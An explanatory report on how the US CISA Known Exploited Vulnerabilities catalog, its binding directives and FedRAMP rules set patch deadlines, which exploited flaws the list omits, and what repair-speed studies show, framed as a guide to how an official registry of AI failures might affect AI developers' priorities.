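# How government lists of exploited flaws shape what AI developers choose to fix

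## What is a list of exploited flaws, and whom does it bind?

A list of exploited flaws is a public record of software and hardware weaknesses that have been used in real attacks. It is far shorter than the list of all known weaknesses, most of which have no known use in an attack. Governments keep such lists to help people who run computer systems decide what to fix first, and some set deadlines. The best documented is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, or KEV catalog, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened in November 2021 with about 290 entries. By early December 2026 it had 1,814, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, a tracker built from CISA's data.

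The catalog now covers AI software. On 18 November 2026, CISA added a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes an application's requests to language models from different companies, and gave US civilian agencies 14 days to deal with it. There is not yet an official registry of how people have exploited AI systems to cause harm, but the catalog is a working model for one. Its effects on the people who write and repair software therefore give some indication of how such a registry would affect AI developers.

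### Flaws, patches and scores

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect that someone can use to break the security of software or hardware. To repair it, the developer releases a patch, which is a corrected version of the software, and whoever runs the software then has to install it. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, released patches for two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to run code on a web server without logging in, as Alspach reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026).

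The two flaws have the identifiers CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each identifier is a public reference number that lets the person who finds a flaw, the developer who patches it and the administrator who installs the patch know they are referring to the same one.

Both flaws have a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10. Such ratings usually use CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, whose base score reflects how much damage a flaw allows and how easy it is to exploit, but not whether anyone has exploited it. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A flaw can have a high CVSS score and a very low EPSS probability, for instance because an attack would need rare skill or an unusual set-up. A KEV entry records that someone has already exploited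 the flaw.

PHP2Shell's severity rating and KEV entry came days apart. On 21 October, CISA urged every organisation to patch at once, although it had not yet observed any exploitation, according to gHale's *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (2026). Greig's *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (2026) reports that CISA added both flaws to the catalog on the evening of 26 October and ordered civilian agencies to patch by 29 October. By then, security companies had seen thousands of failed attempts, and CISA counts an attempt as exploitation.

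### The 2021 directive

CISA created the catalog through a binding operational directive, an order that US civilian federal agencies are legally required to follow to protect their systems. National security systems and certain military and intelligence systems are exempt. The directive, *BOD 22-01*, gave agencies two weeks to repair a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE identifier dated from before 2021. CISA could change these deadlines in cases of grave risk. A flaw needed a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy to enter the catalog.

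CISA introduced the new system because attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws. An agency that fixed flaws in order of CVSS score, highest first, would spend much of its time on flaws that were rated severe but that no attacker had used. It would also miss some that mattered, because attackers often chain flaws, entering a network through one with a modest score and then using others to gain wider privileges.

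CISA also reported that, of the flaws attackers used, 42% were in use on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three quarters within 28 days. These figures support fixing flaws quickly, but they also suggest that a two-week deadline is too long. An agency that took the full two weeks would have left many of these flaws open while attackers were first using them.

CISA granted no waivers from BOD 22-01, and an agency that could not apply the remedy in time had to take the product off its network. Enforcement, however, was weak. Agencies reported their progress, mostly through a shared dashboard, and CISA sent a yearly status report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* describes the arrangement as one that required reports without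 penalising agencies that missed the deadlines. If BOD 22-01 did speed up repairs, fear of a penalty is therefore an unlikely reason. It is more likely that agencies had clearer priorities or did not want to look bad in front of the budget office.

### The 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, which CISA (2026) said would harmonise and improve BOD 22-01 and an older order on internet-facing systems. The catalog stayed in use. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that attackers who use AI may leave defenders even less time between the release of a patch and the first attack. CISA also wanted to let agencies put off low-risk repairs openly, so the new deadlines cover unlisted flaws as well as listed ones.

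The answers to four questions determine the deadline. CERT/CC, the security centre at Carnegie Mellon University whose method CISA used, gives the exact definitions in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

- Is the machine publicly exposed, meaning that strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets through to breaking in?
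- Does a successful attack give total control of the software (or disclose everything on the system), or only partial control?

CISA publishes its own answers to the last three questions for every CVE identifier. Each agency must determine exposure itself, because that depends on where the machine sits on the network. The same flaw can therefore have different deadlines on two machines in the same building.

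The answers combine in sixteen ways. Pairing each unlisted case with its listed twin makes the effect of a KEV entry easy to see:

| Publicly exposed? | Attack automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if unlisted | Deadline if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
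| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine, whenever that comes.

CVE-2026-7262, for example, is a PHP flaw that became public in May 2026. The program follows a reference to a place in memory that holds nothing, which typically causes a crash. The record republished by CIRCL (2026), a Luxembourg security centre, includes CISA's answers that no exploitation is known, that attacks can be automated, and that an attacker would gain partial control. An agency that runs the affected version has 14 days to fix it on a public website and 60 days on an internal server that outsiders cannot reach. If attackers start to use the flaw and CISA lists it, the deadlines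 drop to 3 days for the website and 14 for the internal server. If the agency then takes the website off the public internet, its deadline goes from 3 days to 14, because the deadlines change when the facts do, as the law firm Covington explains on its blog Inside Privacy.

A KEV entry shortens the deadline in seven of the eight rows, and in two of those it sets a 14-day deadline where there was no fixed date. In the eighth row, which covers the most dangerous flaws, agencies already have 3 days, so listing adds only the forensic check. Some unlisted flaws are also now due before listed ones. Agencies have 3 days to fix an unlisted flaw that gives total control of a public server through an automated attack, but 14 days to fix many listed flaws on internal machines. CISA has in effect reduced its list from the main test of urgency to one of four tests.

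The forensic check exists because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. It applies only to listed flaws that give total control, and only if the machine is exposed or the attack can be automated. According to Inside Privacy's summary of CISA's guidance, an agency should work out within 2 hours of the listing whether the check applies. Within 24 hours it should save the evidence that vanishes when a computer is switched off and install critical patches. A report on what happened is due 48 to 72 hours after the listing. The directive is vague about what counts as an adequate check. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) predicts that most agencies will search their logs for known signs of intrusion.

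IANS Research, which advises security teams, also says the deadlines are shorter than those of most well-run companies and include weekends and holidays. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in SecurityWeek, welcomes the move away from CVSS but objects that CISA still judges each flaw by itself. Greene thinks the danger depends heavily on whether the machine lies on a path to accounts with wide powers, and none of the four questions covers that.

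Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, but CISA has already set short ones. Its October entries for PHP2Shell allowed 3 days, and the other recent deadlines that 0dayNews records are 3 or 14 days.

### How an agency's deadline reaches a software maker

Neither directive binds the company that wrote the flawed software. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," Butera, a CISA official, told AFCEA, an association for military communications. Pressure on developers is therefore indirect, and some forms of it are much stronger than others.

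The most obvious pressure on suppliers is customer demand. BOD 22-01 required agencies to remove any product they could not repair from their networks, which gave suppliers a reason to provide fixes. But this pressure is limited because CISA lists a flaw only if it has a clear remedy, so the original developer has usually written the patch before the deadline starts to run. Suppliers that have built someone else's component into their own product are more likely to still lack a patch. CISA tells agencies that use such products to get a patch from the supplier. PHP2Shell affected suppliers of this kind. Cisco and Oracle both sell products that contain PHP, and Alspach describes both companies publishing lists of affected products and directing customers to fixes. But Oracle published its first notice the day before CISA listed the flaws, so the listing cannot have prompted it.

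Contracts are a firmer way to bind suppliers. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that BOD 26-04 does not apply to federal contractors, but CISA has told agencies to review their contracts so that suppliers who run or support agency systems do not cause them to miss their deadlines. Wiley expects contracting officers to start writing the new requirements into contracts. The firm also calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws for which no patch exists. That gap matters particularly for developers, because those are the flaws they still have to fix.

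The list binds companies that sell online services most strongly through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which certifies cloud services for use by federal agencies. Six days after BOD 26-04 appeared, FedRAMP (2026) announced that its new rules on flaws would become mandatory for every certified service on 7 December 2026. They had been due in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. The rules require providers to repair listed flaws on CISA's timelines unless they have a valid technical reason not to, and to assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it cannot. Providers still have some flexibility, such as blocking attackers' access to a flaw, which can remove the need for a full repair.

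FedRAMP also has the sanction that BOD 22-01 lacked. A service that does not follow the rules can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, and all agencies receive notice of the plan. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. Some companies have objected that they lack the staff to fix exploitable flaws within days. The programme's director, Pete Waterman, replied that companies that cannot fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be selling to the government, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

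These rules can apply to AI developers. In November 2026 Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first company to gain full certification at the middle level of FedRAMP's new, faster process, as Will reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026). An AI company that wants to sell an online service to federal agencies must meet CISA's deadlines as a condition of the sale, even though CISA has no authority over the company.

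Being public gives the catalog its weakest but perhaps its widest influence. Anyone can read it, and CISA recommends the approach behind BOD 26-04 to any organisation that wants to improve its security. IANS Research expects other security standards to move towards the same deadlines and insurers to write parts of the directive into their policies. The firm sells advice on the subject, and it made these forecasts within weeks of the directive, before anyone could have measured the effect.

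### Installing a fix and writing one

Either the developer who writes the patch or the user who installs it can delay the repair of a flaw. A user may be a ministry, a hospital or someone with a blog. The directives set deadlines for users, and most of the evidence on whether listing works measures how soon users install patches that already exist. These figures are not evidence of what developers choose to work on.

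PHP2Shell shows how wide the gap can be between releasing a patch and installing it. PHP's maintainers had released patches by 21 October. About a week later, according to a count that Greig cites, a little over 10 million of the 42 million PHP services visible to the internet-scanning company Censys had been patched. The listing can't account for much of this patching, as it came only a day or so before the count. Many of the unpatched services may never be updated, since security experts believe that millions of websites run versions of PHP too old to update. A consultant told Alspach that large organisations with security teams patch at once, while small and medium-sized businesses without the budget suffer.

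The developers' work was also unfinished. In November, PHP's maintainers released another round of patches, partly because the PHP2Shell fix had been incomplete, as Arghire reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). An agency that installed the original fix by the 29 October deadline would have counted as compliant, even though it still needed a further patch.

With online services, the distinction between those who write a fix and those who install it largely disappears. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers does both, and its customers can do neither. A deadline for installing a fix is therefore also a deadline for writing it, which is one reason FedRAMP's rules may influence these developers' choices more than CISA's directive ever influenced the makers of ordinary software.

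### Symmetric user risk

Whether that influence is good or bad depends on what the developer would otherwise have fixed. This report compares fixes throughout by symmetric user risk, a standard that ranks them by the harm they prevent and counts each user's harm equally. A lost hour or an injury counts the same whether the user works for a federal agency or has a free account at home. The value of a fix is the reduction in each user's chance of harm multiplied by the size of that harm, added up over all users. If some fixes take longer than others, this total is divided by the work involved.

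Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI product has two flaws and each takes its developer a week to fix. One is on a government list and exposes 2,000 users to a 5% chance each week of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $100,000 a week. The other is on no list and exposes a million users to a 0.1% chance each week of losing $500, an expected loss of $500,000 a week. By symmetric user risk, the developer should fix the unlisted flaw first. If a deadline makes it fix the listed flaw first instead, users lose $400,000 more in expectation, a kind of loss called displacement.

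A list need not have this effect. CISA used the 4% figure to argue that people who chose repairs by CVSS score were guessing badly about which flaws attackers would use. A list that corrects those guesses brings the order of repair closer to symmetric user risk. But the four questions in BOD 26-04 measure danger to a system. None covers how many people depend on a machine or what they stand to lose if it fails, so the questions reflect harm to those people only to the extent that it coincides with danger to the system.

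The gap could be wider for AI, because an AI failure (any harmful or unintended behaviour of an AI system) can hurt people without an attacker or a flaw that would qualify for a CVE identifier. An official registry of exploited AI failures could lead developers to prevent more harm, or it could draw them away from the failures that harm users most.

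## Which exploited flaws reach the list, and whose risk do they reflect?

CISA lists only some of the flaws that attackers use. In a guide for the security company runZero, Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, writes that a listed flaw needs a CVE identifier, evidence of exploitation, a workable remedy and relevance to US federal civilian interests. CISA's public explanation of the catalog, *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, does not include the requirement of federal relevance. That requirement appears to come from BOD 22-01, in which CISA reserved the catalog for exploited flaws that "carry significant risk to the federal enterprise".

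### What each condition excludes

Software companies, open-source projects and other organisations volunteer to assign CVE identifiers, but attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before it has one. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, describe how CISA's staff work with suppliers and the CVE programme to get identifiers for such flaws. Beardsley says that a missing identifier often only delays a flaw's listing. AI failures that do not qualify as vulnerabilities cannot get an identifier, so they are permanently excluded from the list.

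The remedy is usually a patch, but a change of settings can be enough, and occasionally the only remedy is to stop using the product. If none of these is realistic, CISA leaves the flaw off the list. Beardsley's extreme example is an unpatched flaw in a core part of Windows with no simple workaround. CISA would not tell agencies to stop using Windows, because that would leave millions of federal users without a working computer. A flaw can therefore stay off the list partly because so many people depend on the software, which, by symmetric user risk, is a reason for the developer to fix it first.

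CISA's search for a remedy also puts some pressure on developers before a flaw enters the catalog. When staff cannot find a patch, they contact the manufacturer and urge it to release one sooner, according to Goldstein and colleagues. This is one of the few ways the catalog directly affects the people who write fixes. Figures that start on the day of listing would miss any effect of this contact.

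CISA's definition of exploitation includes failed attempts and attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers that defenders set up to attract attackers. It does not include proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how an attack would work, or scanning the internet for vulnerable machines.

The evidence must also come from a source that CISA considers credible, such as an industry partner, a trusted researcher or another government body. CISA also pays for threat intelligence services that report honeypot detections and malware sightings, according to SC Media's *CISA details known exploited vulnerabilities considerations*. Staff can still miss attacks. Goldstein and colleagues note that skilled intruders leave very few traces, and that even the manufacturer of the flawed software may not be tracking the first attacks.

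Beardsley says federal relevance covers technology common in federal systems, as well as critical infrastructure and, in some cases, the systems of state and local governments or key allies. A flaw in a payroll program that only small firms in one foreign country use would presumably not qualify, even if attackers had used it to rob many of those firms.

### BlackLotus

CVE-2022-21894 shows that an exploited flaw in one of the world's most widely used products can stay off the list for years. It affects Secure Boot, which stops a computer from loading untrusted software as it starts up. An attacker who already has administrator rights on a Windows machine can use the flaw to load malicious code before Windows loads. Microsoft released a patch in January 2022. Late that year, criminals began advertising BlackLotus, a malicious program that used the flaw, and the security company ESET confirmed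 in March 2023 that the program was real.

The flaw has an identifier, and federal agencies use Windows widely. The flaw's record in GCVE (2022), a public vulnerability database, includes CISA's assessment that exploitation is "active".

Microsoft's patch does not fully fix the flaw, because someone also has to carry out manual steps that stop the computer from accepting the old, vulnerable start-up files. Beardsley wrote in January 2026 that the flaw was still not in the catalog because it had no straightforward fix, even though the US National Security Agency had published a guide to dealing with it. It was still missing in June 2026, according to a data feed that GCVE reproduces. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* does not show it among CISA's additions between 28 October and 23 November.

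Attackers still use it. In October 2026 the security company Kaspersky described BlackX, a new program modelled on BlackLotus. A group with suspected links to China had used BlackX against diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. According to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026), the program works on patched machines whose owners have not done the manual steps. Kaspersky's researchers think the attackers were counting on few organisations knowing that the steps mattered.

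If so, a KEV entry that explained the manual steps might have helped, at least at the many organisations that follow the catalog. The example has limited weight, though, because the flaw has a CVSS score of only 4.4 and an attacker needs administrator rights to use it. It therefore makes an existing break-in harder to detect and remove rather than causing a new one.

The omission does affect the deadlines in BOD 26-04, however. CISA judges that attackers cannot automate the attack but that it gives them total control. On a computer that outsiders cannot reach, agencies have 14 days to fix a flaw of this kind if it is listed, but can wait until the next scheduled upgrade if it is not. CISA also judges that attackers are actively using the flaw, but this does not change the deadline until the flaw is in the catalog.

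### Why CISA is cautious

A KEV entry creates work for more than 100 federal agencies. Beardsley calls each entry "a million-dollar bug", without giving a calculation, and says that a mistaken or even questionable entry would waste public money and damage CISA's reputation for reliability. VulnCheck, a private company that keeps a longer list of exploited flaws, has less of this problem because its customers can ignore an entry.

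The two kinds of mistake also differ in who notices them. If CISA lists a flaw wrongly, the error is public and a hundred agencies can complain, but if it leaves out a flaw it should have listed, most victims of the attacks will never learn that an entry might have protected them. An organisation in that position will probably wait for better evidence more often than would be justified if both mistakes were equally risky for users.

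Beardsley found that ready-made attack tools often appear days, weeks or years before a flaw's KEV entry. Publishing such a tool makes attacks more likely, but CISA has to wait until someone uses it before listing the flaw. Once CISA has the evidence, it adds the flaw within 24 hours, according to SC Media. Office routine also seems to affect the timing. By mid-January 2026, CISA had only ever added one flaw on a weekend, and it had added unusually few on Fridays.

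The caution makes the catalog reliable. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9*, a statistical study of the catalog, concluded that a listed flaw is almost certainly a real threat. The study also provides the best-known figure for how much CISA leaves out.

### How much the list leaves out

The research firm Cyentia and the technology company Cisco compared the catalog with signs of exploitation in data from 9.6 million machines and other assets. They found that about 94% of the flaws with reliable signs of exploitation were not in the catalog. At the time, the catalog had about 1,000 entries, or 0.5% of the just over 200,000 published flaws. It was little more than half its present size.

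If all of the roughly 1,000 listed flaws also appeared in Cisco's data, where they made up 6% of exploited flaws, then Cisco recorded about 17,000 exploited flaws, or around 8% of the 200,000 published. CISA had said in 2021 that attackers used fewer than 4% of published flaws, which would be fewer than 8,000 out of 200,000. The figures come from different years, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Cisco and CISA were not counting the same thing. For example, automated monitoring on this scale may record some scanning as an attack, and CISA does not count scanning.

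A stricter definition would still leave a gap. If the true number of exploited flaws was close to CISA's ceiling of 8,000, a catalog of 1,000 entries covered only about an eighth of them. CISA also counts failed attempts, which monitoring detects in large numbers.

Cyentia also found that about 38% of the exploitation attempts in its study targeted flaws more than ten years old, many of which are underrepresented in CISA's catalog. CISA's conditions don't exclude flaws because of their age. More likely, nobody brought CISA the evidence, or CISA saw little federal interest in products that old.

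A second study produced a similar figure but measured something else. BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits* reports that Miggo Security took more than 24,000 flaws from GitHub's public advisories on open-source software, matched 572 exploits to them, and found that 88% of the flaws with exploits were not in the catalog. An exploit here seems to mean code that can carry out an attack, whether or not anyone has used it on a victim. CISA does not accept such code as evidence. The 88% is therefore the share of flaws attackers could use fairly easily that are missing from the catalog, not the share of real attacks on open-source software that CISA missed.

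The companies behind both studies, Cisco and Miggo, benefit if customers believe that the free government list is not enough. Cisco sells security products, and Miggo sells software that detects attacks as they happen. Miggo argues that catalogs will always be too slow and that companies need this kind of software. These interests are not a reason to dismiss the figures.

In a count for runZero, another security company, Beardsley found that 483 (32%) of the catalog's 1,488 entries on 14 January 2026 could give an attacker immediate entry to a system. Beardsley counted a flaw if it was reachable over a network, needed no login or action by the victim, and let the attacker change data freely. The other entries require something more, such as a user visiting a malicious website, or give the attacker less power to change data.

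Many listed flaws are also unlikely to be exploited again soon. 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage* reports that on 30 November 2026, EPSS estimated a less than 10% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days for 710 of the 1,807 entries in CISA's catalog. A past attack is a weak predictor of future harm, and a developer who worked through the catalog in order would fix some flaws that pose little current danger while leaving unlisted ones that attackers are using now.

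### Home users, small firms and other countries

The 94% and 88% figures combine all kinds of product, so they do not show who bears the risk from unlisted flaws. VulnCheck's list offers a way to find out. VulnCheck can list a flaw that has no remedy or federal relevance, and Beardsley says its list is widely regarded as more expansive than CISA's and is sometimes first to report exploitation. The list includes the BlackLotus flaw, according to *CVE-2022-21894*, a page from EIP, a service that tracks exploits.

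The useful comparison would be the share of known exploited flaws that CISA lists for each type of product. If VulnCheck listed 200 exploited flaws in home routers and 200 in office servers, and CISA listed 40 of the router flaws and 120 of the server flaws, CISA would cover 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. That would be good evidence of a skew against home users. The same test would work for WordPress plugins (add-ons by outside developers for WordPress, a program for running websites) and for software that is popular in only one region. Counting CISA's entries can't settle the matter, because the count doesn't show how many flaws of each type attackers used.

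CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* covers some products that small organizations use. It includes flaws in products from Ubiquiti and Zyxel, which make network equipment for homes and small firms as well as larger customers. In November 2026, CISA added a flaw in Synology's storage devices, which are common in small offices, and one in WordPress itself. The WordPress entry is not evidence about plugins, because each plugin has its own code and flaws.

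Some entries concern attacks whose main victims are unlikely to be federal employees. The ten listed flaws with the lowest EPSS scores in January 2026 were all in Apple products. Beardsley explains that attacks on iPhones tend to target particular people, usually journalists and civil rights activists in repressive parts of the world. These flaws probably meet the federal condition because civil servants also carry iPhones.

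This suggests that any skew depends more on the product than on the victim. People outside the US government benefit from the catalog when they use the same technology as the government, as they often do. Microsoft accounts for 392 of the 1,811 entries in 0dayNews' *KEV Vulnerabilities Used in Ransomware Campaigns*, more than a fifth. A household with a Windows laptop shares much of that risk with a federal department. Those most likely to lose out rely on products that agencies and critical infrastructure rarely use.

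There is a little more data for other countries. 0dayNews compared CISA's catalog with two European lists on 30 November 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had marked 92 flaws as exploited, and 20 of them were not in CISA's catalog. CIRCL had listed 30, and 5 of them were not in the catalog. In this comparison, CISA's catalog lacked roughly a fifth of the flaws on the European lists.

This comparison may make CISA's list look better than it is. 0dayNews warns that ENISA's entries can also carry CISA's label, so some of the 72 shared flaws may not be independent findings. The European lists are also much smaller than CISA's, and they cover countries whose offices run much the same software as American ones. They provide little information about attacks in Africa, Latin America or Central Asia.

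CISA's sources of evidence could also skew the list. Most entries begin with information from security companies, incident responders, infrastructure operators and other government bodies. A bank that pays for monitoring is more likely to notice and report an attack than a family with a hijacked camera. Honeypots, which are decoy systems, partly correct for this because an attacker who targets the whole internet will hit them along with home devices. They are less likely to detect a scam aimed at a few hundred customers of a local business.

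Software companies also differ in how much they disclose. Beardsley says that some share details quickly because they believe a KEV entry strongly motivates customers to patch, while others hold back to protect their reputations. The catalog may therefore overrepresent flaws from candid companies relative to the danger their products pose. AI developers would have the same reputational reason to withhold details from an official registry that relied on their own reports.

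### CISA's reply and the new nomination form

CISA has never presented the catalog as complete. When it passed 1,000 entries, Goldstein and colleagues called it "a starting point, not a finish line" and wrote that concentrating on exploited flaws was "absolutely necessary" but not sufficient. They also wanted each organisation to rank the entries by how it used each product, and BOD 26-04 has since partly built this approach into its deadlines.

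This is a fair answer to anyone who expected a full inventory, but it is less convincing as a description of how people use the catalog. CISA calls it the "authoritative source" of flaws that attackers have exploited, and Beardsley observes that many people treat it as a simple checklist. An administrator with little time could easily take a flaw's absence to mean that nobody is using it, which would be a mistake in the case of BlackLotus.

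CISA has tried to narrow the part of the gap caused by missing information. On 21 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced a web form for nominating flaws for the catalog. Researchers, software suppliers and industry partners can use it, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s new KEV nomination form opens reporting to vendors and researchers*. They could already send evidence by email, and still can, so the form only makes nomination easier.

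CISA's paperwork for its nomination form allows for as many as 2,725 submissions a year, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Announces KEV Nominations* (2026). CISA added 324 entries to the list between January and 27 November, up from 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Even at this faster pace, it would add only about one flaw for every eight nominations it has planned for. Some nominations will be duplicates, and others will fail for lack of evidence.

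The form does not relax the three published conditions, so a researcher who nominated the BlackLotus flaw would presumably face the same objection as before. CISA's notice does not mention federal relevance, so someone with good evidence of attacks on a device found only in homes could meet every published requirement and still be unable to tell whether CISA would list the flaw.

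## Do listed flaws get fixed sooner?

A KEV entry protects people only if it leads someone to fix the flaw sooner. Organisations fix listed flaws much faster than unlisted ones, and federal agencies, which must meet CISA's deadlines, meet them more often than other organisations do. The list's own effect is harder to determine, because CISA tends to list flaws that many organisations would have fixed quickly anyway.

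### Bitsight's scans

The best-known comparison comes from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security. Bitsight scans the whole internet for vulnerable software, so it can observe organisations that have never installed its products. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used its scans of 1.4 million organisations during 2023. The scans covered 7,772 flaws, including 195 from the catalog, about a fifth of the catalog's entries at the time. Bitsight can detect flaws only on machines that face the internet, and only if it can recognise them without exploiting them, so it misses most flaws in the programs on people's laptops.

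Bitsight recorded when it first and last saw each flaw at each organisation. Many flaws were still there at the last scan, and leaving them out would make repair look faster than it was. Edwards therefore used the Kaplan-Meier method from medical research, which calculates the share of flaws under observation that remain unfixed each day and multiplies these daily shares together. If 100 organisations have a flaw and 10 fix it on the first day, 90% still have it. If Bitsight then loses sight of 30 of the others, and 6 of the remaining 60 fix the flaw on the second day, 90% of those 60 still have it. The method then estimates that 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of all the organisations still have the flaw. The median repair time is the day on which this estimate falls to 50%.

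The median time to fix was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones, so organisations fixed listed flaws about 3.5 times as fast. Even so, 174 days is much longer than the three weeks CISA usually allowed at the time. Organisations met the deadline for only 40% of the listed flaws that Bitsight detected. The on-time rate varied widely between flaws. It was more than 60% for BlueKeep, a well-known Windows flaw, but only about 9% for one critical flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server.

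### Federal agencies

Federal civilian agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws by CISA's deadlines than other organisations did, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met the deadline 53.6% of the time and other organisations 34.2%.

This is better evidence about the effect of a deadline than the ratio of 3.5, because it compares how different organisations treat listed flaws instead of comparing listed flaws with unlisted ones. But agencies differ from other organisations in more than their legal duties. Many are large, and Edwards found that larger organisations fix listed flaws faster. Agencies may also fix unlisted flaws faster, a possibility Edwards did not examine. However, government bodies as a whole were among the slowest to fix listed flaws, apparently because state and local governments were slow, so being part of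 government probably does not explain the agencies' better record.

CISA's own figures also suggest that agencies fix listed flaws sooner because they are required to. When the catalog passed 1,000 entries, Goldstein and colleagues reported that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws since November 2021. The share of listed flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at agencies, compared with 31% at the state and local governments and infrastructure operators that use CISA's scanning service but have no duty to meet the deadlines. However, CISA did not publish the starting levels, and the early catalog contained many old flaws, so part of the agencies' improvement may come from clearing a one-time backlog.

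CISA also reported that listed flaws took nine days less to fix on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days less for listed flaws on internet-facing machines. These gaps are far smaller than Bitsight's 447 days. CISA's figures seem to describe agencies. If so, the gaps may be smaller because agencies fix unlisted flaws much sooner than other organisations do.

### The 2026 figures

More recent data suggest that organisations are fully fixing a smaller share of listed flaws and taking longer to do it. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, includes scanning data from more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38% the year before. They left 16% entirely unfixed, up from 12%, and fixed the rest on some machines but not others. The median time to a full fix rose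 from 32 days to 43.

The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records and published its own analysis, *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). The analysis found that the median time from detecting a listed flaw to fixing it was 9 days in the year to October 2025, the same as the year before. By October 2025, organisations had closed 91% of the instances in Qualys's records.

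The 26% and 91% look contradictory, but they count different things. If a company has 1,000 laptops with the same flaw and patches 950 of them, Qualys counts 950 repairs out of 1,000. Verizon counts one flaw that the company has not fully fixed. Similar differences make the medians impossible to compare directly:

| Source | What counts as one case | Start of the clock | Cases still open | Median for listed flaws |
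|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards | One flaw at one organisation, seen from the internet | First sighting | Included | 174 days |
| Verizon | One flaw on all of an organisation's affected machines | Detection | Left out | 43 days |
| Qualys | One flaw on one machine | Detection | Left out | 9 days |

The median time to fix a flaw can change greatly depending on whether it includes cases that are still open. If ten machines have a flaw, and three are patched after 5, 9 and 13 days while seven are still unpatched a year later, the median is 9 days for the patched machines but more than a year for all ten. Verizon's median of 43 days must cover only the fixed cases, because organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws and a median for all of them would lie beyond the end of the data.

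Open cases explain only part of the gap between Qualys and Bitsight. Qualys also tracked every instance, repaired or not, from the day CISA listed the flaw. In the latest year 68% were still open after a week and 35% after four weeks, so half were closed in less than a month. Part of the remaining difference is probably that organisations that pay for a scanner are likely to be more careful than average. The type of machine also matters, because Qualys's records include many ordinary computers, which are often easier to update than the servers and network equipment that Bitsight sees. For some server and network products, Qualys's repair times are as long as Bitsight's. The median repair took 232 days for a flaw in IOS XE, the software in many Cisco routers, and 530 days for one in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs.

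Verizon and Qualys both attribute the recent decline to a growing workload. The median organisation had 16 different listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and the number of instances in Qualys's records rose by 78%. Abbasi (2026), writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says that the load grew and that defenders did not slow down. Qualys has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells automated repair, but Verizon reached a similar conclusion.

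The average time from detection to repair fell from 32.0 to 23.6 days, but this is weaker evidence that organisations were working faster than Qualys suggests. The average leaves out open cases, whose share rose from 3.6% to 8.9%. If organisations gave up on their hardest repairs, the average would fall even if nobody worked faster.

If workload is the cause, a longer list could slow the repair of each flaw on it. But neither Verizon nor Qualys compared listed flaws with unlisted ones, so their figures can't show whether adding a flaw to the KEV list still gets it fixed sooner.

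### Would organisations have fixed these flaws quickly anyway?

The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* presented Bitsight's study as evidence that the catalog was having a "tangibly positive effect". Listed and unlisted flaws differ in ways that affect how soon people fix them, so the ratio of 3.5 does not show that the catalog had this effect.

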